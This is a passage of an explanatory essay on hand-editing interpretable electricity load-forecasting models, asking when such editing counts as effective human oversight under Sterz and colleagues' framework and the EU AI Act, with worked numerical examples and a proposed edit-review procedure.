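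Expertise may not be enough to protect people from a biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

#### Checking a case and checking a model

In all these experiments, people judged individual cases. Editing usually starts with inspecting the model itself, where transparency has a clearer benefit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartment after seeing from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

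The same curves could therefore help an engineer who audits the model each spring but distract an operator who checks tomorrow's forecast. None of the studies of editing measured whether people became better or worse at spotting a model's mistakes after editing it. Editors know where to look, but they may also be reluctant to doubt a curve they drew.

### How edits can make a model harder to read

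Every split adds a curve. One more hardly matters, but an operator who started with 12 leaves and made three splits a year would have 27 leaves after five years. Peng and colleagues warn that too many prototypes produce similar patterns that are hard to tell apart. Ming and Qu found that their review classifier's accuracy levelled off above about 40 prototypes, and they suggest adding more only while the improvement stays above a chosen threshold. An operator could apply the same rule to each split and undo those that bring little benefit. Editing can also reduce the number of components, as when Ming and Qu deleted five prototypes.

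A prototype's name can become misleading, because a refit can change which days the prototype responds to without changing its name. To check a name, an engineer could hide it, show a colleague the days on which the prototype has the most weight, and ask what those days have in common. If the colleague answers "quiet winter days" but the prototype is named "Spring Festival", the name needs changing.

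Automatic changes can confuse even the person who made the original edit. When CoExplain suggested swapping age and cholesterol in one participant's tree, the participant was confused because they had chosen a different order. A load engineer could be similarly confused by a refit that alters curves they hadn't touched.

#### When a curve mixes data and belief

A redrawn curve can mislead readers by looking as though it came entirely from the data. For example, a model's temperature curve might show load falling above 39 °C, and an engineer might raise that part because air conditioning should keep increasing the load, while leaving the other curves unchanged.

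| Temperature | Days in the data | Learned from the data (GW) | Added by the engineer (GW) | Curve in use (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–37 °C | 40 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 37–39 °C | 12 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 39–41 °C | 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

A chart of the last column shows a steady rise. A new colleague would reasonably conclude that past load kept rising in extreme heat, although the learned curve fell there. The colleague might even cite the chart as evidence for the belief it was based on.

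In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger, 2024), 57 people rated the mental effort of reading curves from additive models, across 144 plots. The number of kinks (local peaks and troughs) predicted the ratings well enough for the researchers to build a simple model from it. The engineer's edit removes a kink, so it probably also makes the curve feel simpler while hiding what the data showed.

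Marking the edited part avoids this. The chart could draw the stretch above 39 °C as a dashed line, with the learned curve in grey beneath it and the number of days alongside. The program could divide each forecast in the same way. If the base load is 50 GW and the other curves contribute nothing, the forecast for a day at 40 °C is

50 + 7.5 (learned) + 1.5 (edited) = 59 GW

If the load turns out to be 58 GW, the engineer can see that the forecast was 1 GW too high with the edit and would have been 0.5 GW too low without it. The engineer was right to raise the learned curve, but raised it too far. Without the mark, a reviewer would see only that the temperature curve was 1 GW too high, and might blame the data.

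This division works only if the other curves stay fixed. After a refit, they may have absorbed part of the edit, so the engineer should also keep a version refitted without the edit. The difference between the two forecasts shows the edit's full effect. A split prototype needs a different label, such as "split by an engineer, curves learned from data", because the engineer chose where to divide the days but didn't draw the new curves.

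Marks add information to a chart, and the apartment experiments suggest that extra information can distract people from the case in front of them. One solution is to show the marks only on the charts that engineers use for audits, and to alert the operator on duty only when a forecast depends on an edited part. On the 40 °C day, the alert could show that 1.5 GW of the forecast comes from an engineer's edit in a range with only two days of data.

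## When does editing amount to human oversight?

Editing a forecasting model amounts to oversight when the editor is watching for risks and can do something about them. An engineer who redraws a temperature curve in March may have no way to stop a bad forecast in July. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They count adjusting a system's parameters as one form of this influence, but they don't count engineering decisions as oversight. Component editing could be either. Redrawing a curve adjusts parameters, while choosing which prototype to split looks more like engineering, so the type of edit can't settle whether the editor is overseeing the model.

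### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), and if they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), can carry the action out (self-control), and want to (fitting intentions). The researchers propose that oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The first three make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with suitable aims. Their definition is based on argument rather than experiments, and it deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting.

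Editing can give an expert real power over forecasts, but Sterz and colleagues warn of pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button, that only seem to make a difference. An editing tool can have pseudo-options too. In ProtoTS, for example, once someone has split a prototype, editing its original curve no longer affects the forecast. An expert can also have some power but too little. If a forecast is 10 units too low on a day when the holiday prototype has a weight of 0.05, the engineer would have to raise the holiday curve by 200 units to correct it.

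Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. Editors can often judge what an intervention would achieve, because they can calculate the effect of a redrawn curve on every past day. They may know much less about the cause of an error. Suppose load exceeds the forecast on five cold evenings because a weather feed reports temperatures that are 4 °C too high. An engineer might blame the model's temperature curve and raise its cold end, even though the curve was correct. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's inputs can be as important as understanding its outputs.

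People have self-control in this sense if they can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying alert. Editing makes this easier, since an engineer working between training runs has days to think, while an operator at the end of a night shift may have only minutes. But both need a real choice. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. An engineer who can only click "accept" on a split that a program proposes might feel similarly detached from the result.

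Suitable aims are the hardest condition for an editing tool to supply. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must prevent unfair decisions but also invite only the candidates who look best. An engineer whose bonus depends on the average forecast error has little reason to care about the few evenings when a shortage is most likely. An engineer at a company that sells electricity might even gain from forecasts that are too high. The tool gives these engineers the same power it gives a colleague who wants to keep the grid safe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

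### Stopping a bad forecast

A hypothetical case shows why an operator needs powers besides editing. On the third day of Spring Festival, a temperature feed gets stuck at 12 °C while the real temperature falls to −2 °C. The midnight forecast predicts a load of 50 GW at 11:00 and 58 GW at the evening peak at 19:00. The actual load at 11:00 is 55 GW, and the operator expects the peak to reach about 66 GW.

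Editing the holiday curve would be the wrong remedy, even if the operator could do it immediately. If the holiday prototype has a weight of 0.665, its curve would have to rise by 12 GW to add the missing 8 GW. That would correct tonight's forecast, but once a technician repaired the feed, forecasts for similar evenings would be 8 GW too high. The operator needs to reject the forecast, warn the people who schedule generators and give them a replacement forecast.

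Rejecting the forecast isn't enough, because the schedulers still need a number. They need a fallback that someone has prepared in advance and that doesn't use the same faulty feed. During a festival, load on the same weekday last week would be a poor fallback, and load on the third day of last year's festival would be a better one. If load at the evening peak that day was 1.2 times the load at 11:00, and today's load at 11:00 was 55 GW, the fallback forecast for tonight's peak is 1.2 × 55 = 66 GW.

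Stopping forecasts cannot replace editing either. If the holiday curve is too low, operators have to notice the problem and reject the forecast on every festival evening until an engineer corrects the curve.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the article's list of what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares that list with what editable components offer.

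| What the overseer must be able to do | What editable components offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Curves that reveal some limits, but no monitoring of live forecasts |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Nothing |
| Interpret its output correctly | A view of which curves make up a forecast |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | Nothing for a forecast already issued |
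| Stop the system safely | Nothing |

Editable components help overseers most with understanding the system. Overseers also need the power to reject a forecast and stop the system, which editable components do not provide. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Sterz and colleagues find little in the law that addresses whether overseers have suitable aims, because it regulates actions rather than intentions.

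These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include some uses in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one planned standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Developers therefore still have no official standard for what counts as effective oversight.

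#### Does the law cover load forecasting?

A load forecaster falls under the electricity category only if its provider intends it to be a safety component. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers health and safety. Systems that only improve performance or efficiency don't qualify unless their failure would cause such danger.

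The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places ordinary demand forecasting outside the high-risk category because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals under human supervision. It acknowledges that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor generator scheduling and affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect. By contrast, it classifies a system as high-risk if the system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown.

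Most load forecasters therefore probably fall outside Article 14. The article would more plausibly cover a forecaster that automatically disconnected customers when it predicted a shortage, because an error could cut off someone's heating in winter. These conclusions are tentative because the examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), which predate the amendment that changed the definition of a safety component. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

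Editing a forecaster that counts as high-risk could itself have legal consequences. The amendment lets providers keep supplying a type of system that was on the market before the rules apply, without new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The amendment's explanation of this rule gives no examples of a significant change, so a utility can't tell from it whether splitting a prototype would count.

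### GAM Changer's safeguards

Software can make edits easier to check. When a user changes a curve in GAM Changer, Wang and colleagues' tool for editing additive models, the program immediately recalculates the model's error. It can do this for all cases, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for one category, such as women, which in a load model could be public holidays. The narrower errors matter because changing a few steps of one curve barely affects the overall error.

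The program also helps users see which other inputs distinguish the cases that an edit affects. If an engineer selects the part of a temperature curve above 39 °C, for example, the affected cases are those with temperatures in that range. For each input, the program calculates how often each value occurs in the training data and among the affected cases, then measures the straight-line distance between the two lists of frequencies.

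| Input | Share of all days | Share of selected days | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 29% | 25% | √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.06 |
| School holiday | 20% | 90% | √(0.70² + 0.70²) = 0.99 |

Each distance has two terms because the share of days outside the category changes by the same amount. GAM Changer lists the inputs with the largest distances first, so the engineer would see that the edit mainly affects forecasts for school holidays.

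The program saves each edit as a separate version, with the time, an identifier and a note where the user can explain why they made it. Users can undo an edit or return to any earlier version, and must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

Wang and colleagues admit that these features do not rule out overfitting, bias or deliberate manipulation. A user who sees the error after every change can keep adjusting a curve until it fits the particular cases being scored, which may come from the training data. The scores for separate groups can reveal harm only to groups recorded in the data. The history keeps whatever reason the user enters, true or not, and users can confirm their own edits. Wang and colleagues call for guidelines on editing and for research on how to audit and regulate it.

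In their study, seven data scientists disagreed about the debt curve in a loan model, which shows how much these safeguards leave to judgment. The researchers had suggested raising the low end of the curve as one of the tasks. Even participants who worked in finance disagreed. Two raised the low end although they found the curve's shape plausible, and another only smoothed the curve. One participant considered it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer could have recorded each of these choices, but a later reviewer would still have to decide which was right.

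All seven participants gave the tool the highest rating for being enjoyable to use. They had volunteered through the online forum of a software library for additive models, so they probably liked such models already. The study did not report testing whether their edits improved the model.

### Acceptance and false assurance

People's willingness to use a tool is a poor measure of how well they control it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Wang and colleagues cite that study as evidence that letting people modify a model increases their trust in it. That trust is useful to a company that wants its staff to adopt a good forecaster, but it can be harmful when a forecast is badly wrong. Suppose a utility lets operators move any forecast by up to 0.5 GW. If a forecast is 5 GW too low, the best adjustment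 still leaves it 4.5 GW too low. Operators who trust the forecast more because they can adjust it may also be slower to reject it, which would make the grid less safe.

Human review can also falsely reassure people outside the control room. Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents on human oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green found little evidence that people can reliably combine their judgment with a system's output to decide better than either would alone. Some people miss a system's errors because they trust it too much, and others trust it too little and override correct outputs. Critics fear that an overseer then mainly legitimises a flawed system. An editable model's edit log could have this effect. A regulator might take a log of 30 edits as evidence that the model is sound, when it shows only that engineers changed the model 30 times.

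Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and others in which people became better at spotting errors after encountering some in training. They also describe a method in which a classifier proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way made the joint decisions more accurate. That result supports well-designed human involvement, but it gives little support for letting an expert redraw a curve however they like.

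Green proposes that institutions show that people can oversee a system before policies rely on them to do so. A utility could test this for editing by giving an engineer 20 copies of a load model, 10 of them with a planted fault, such as a holiday curve whose evening peak comes two hours late. Suppose the engineer repairs 8 of the faulty copies but also makes 6 of the sound ones worse. The engineer has found most of the faults, but 6 of the 14 edits did damage. The utility would learn far more from this test than from the engineer's edit log or opinion of the software.

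### An accountable edit, step by step

The following procedure combines safeguards from GAM Changer with ideas from research on oversight and forecasting. It is not a tested standard, and the numbers are invented.

Since the last Spring Festival, a million rural homes in a province have received electric heaters. Many of these homes are empty most of the winter until families return for the festival. An engineer expects 60% of the heaters to run at 2 kW on festival evenings, which would add 1.2 GW to the load. The Spring Festival prototype has a weight of 0.6 on those evenings, so the engineer proposes raising its curve by 2 GW between 18:00 and 21:00 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

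| Step | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Stated reason | New heaters, whose effect isn't in the training data |
| Predicted effect | 1.2 GW more on nine festival evenings, and less than 0.1 GW more on any other day |
| Held-out test | Load in a pilot county that received its heaters a year earlier |
| Check on unaffected days | Forecasts for four quiet January evenings rise by 0.6 GW |
| Second reviewer | An engineer from another team |
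| Log | Names, dates, old and new curves, test results and the version of the network |
| Reversal | The duty operator may switch back to the old model at any time |
| Expiry date | 1 April, unless the engineer and reviewer renew the edit |

The held-out test is difficult because most of the heaters weren't in place during any past festival. The pilot county offers a partial test, provided that the engineer didn't use its data to estimate the effect. Suppose its 20,000 homes with new heaters added 20 MW on festival evenings, or 1 kW per home. At that rate, the heaters would add 1 GW across the province, slightly less than the engineer predicted. One county at one festival is weak evidence, so the utility should also run the old and edited models side by side during the coming festival and score both afterwards.

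The check on other days reveals a problem. The engineer predicted almost no change outside the festival, but the prototype has a weight of 0.3 on four quiet January evenings. If the old forecasts for those evenings were right, the edit makes them 0.6 GW too high. Whether the edit is still worthwhile depends on how much load the heaters really add. If the old forecasts would be too low by x GW on each of the nine festival evenings, the edit changes the total squared error by

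9 × (1.2² − 2 × 1.2 × x) + 4 × 0.6²

This is negative if x is more than 0.67 GW, which means the edit helps. The pilot county suggests x is about 1 GW, so the edit passes, but the engineer and reviewer might still prefer to split the prototype first and separate the January days from the festival.

The reviewer should estimate the effect of the heaters before seeing the engineer's figure because, as Sterz and colleagues describe, an initial number can anchor people's judgment and draw their attention to information that fits it. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from a forecast that is too high or too low.

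Switching back to the old model is quick, but it can't recover money the utility has already spent on electricity because of the edited forecast. The record should therefore state in advance what would trigger a reversal. For example, the operator could switch back if the edited forecast's error is at least 0.5 GW larger than the old model's on both of the first two evenings.

The expiry date guards against double counting. After the festival, the utility will train the model on data that include the new heaters, so the learned curve will already reflect at least part of their effect. If the utility adds the old 2 GW edit to that curve, some of the effect will be counted twice.

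Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring people to file a report after overriding a system may lead them to leave wrong outputs uncorrected. Operators should therefore be free to reject a bad forecast first and explain why afterwards. The full procedure suits lasting changes to the model, where there is time for a review.

### What editing leaves uncovered

The procedure documents a change to a curve, but the curve's weight in the forecast depends on the encoder, the network that places each day in the model's internal space. Suppose the utility retrains the encoder before the festival, and the prototype's weight on festival evenings falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The 2 GW edit then adds 0.6 GW instead of 1.2 GW, even though the curve is unchanged and the edit log has no new entry.

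The utility could catch this by comparing the prototype weights of a fixed set of past days before and after each retraining. If the weights changed too much, the engineer couldn't repair the encoder by hand but could resize the edit, retrain the encoder or keep the old version.

Editing a curve also leaves the training objective unchanged. If that objective is to minimise the mean absolute error, a forecast that is 1 GW too low at the evening peak counts the same as one that is 1 GW too high at 04:00, though only the first is likely to contribute to a blackout. An engineer can raise the evening curve to allow for this, but the next training run will again weight the two errors equally.

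Other decisions, such as how much reserve to hold and which customers to disconnect first in a shortage, are made outside the model, and the engineer who edits the curves may have no say in them. Under the definition by Sterz and colleagues, several parties can be responsible for the same risk if each has the knowledge and power to avert it. A utility that knows its temperature feed is unreliable and could replace it therefore shares responsibility for the resulting bad forecasts, even if its engineers edit the curves carefully.
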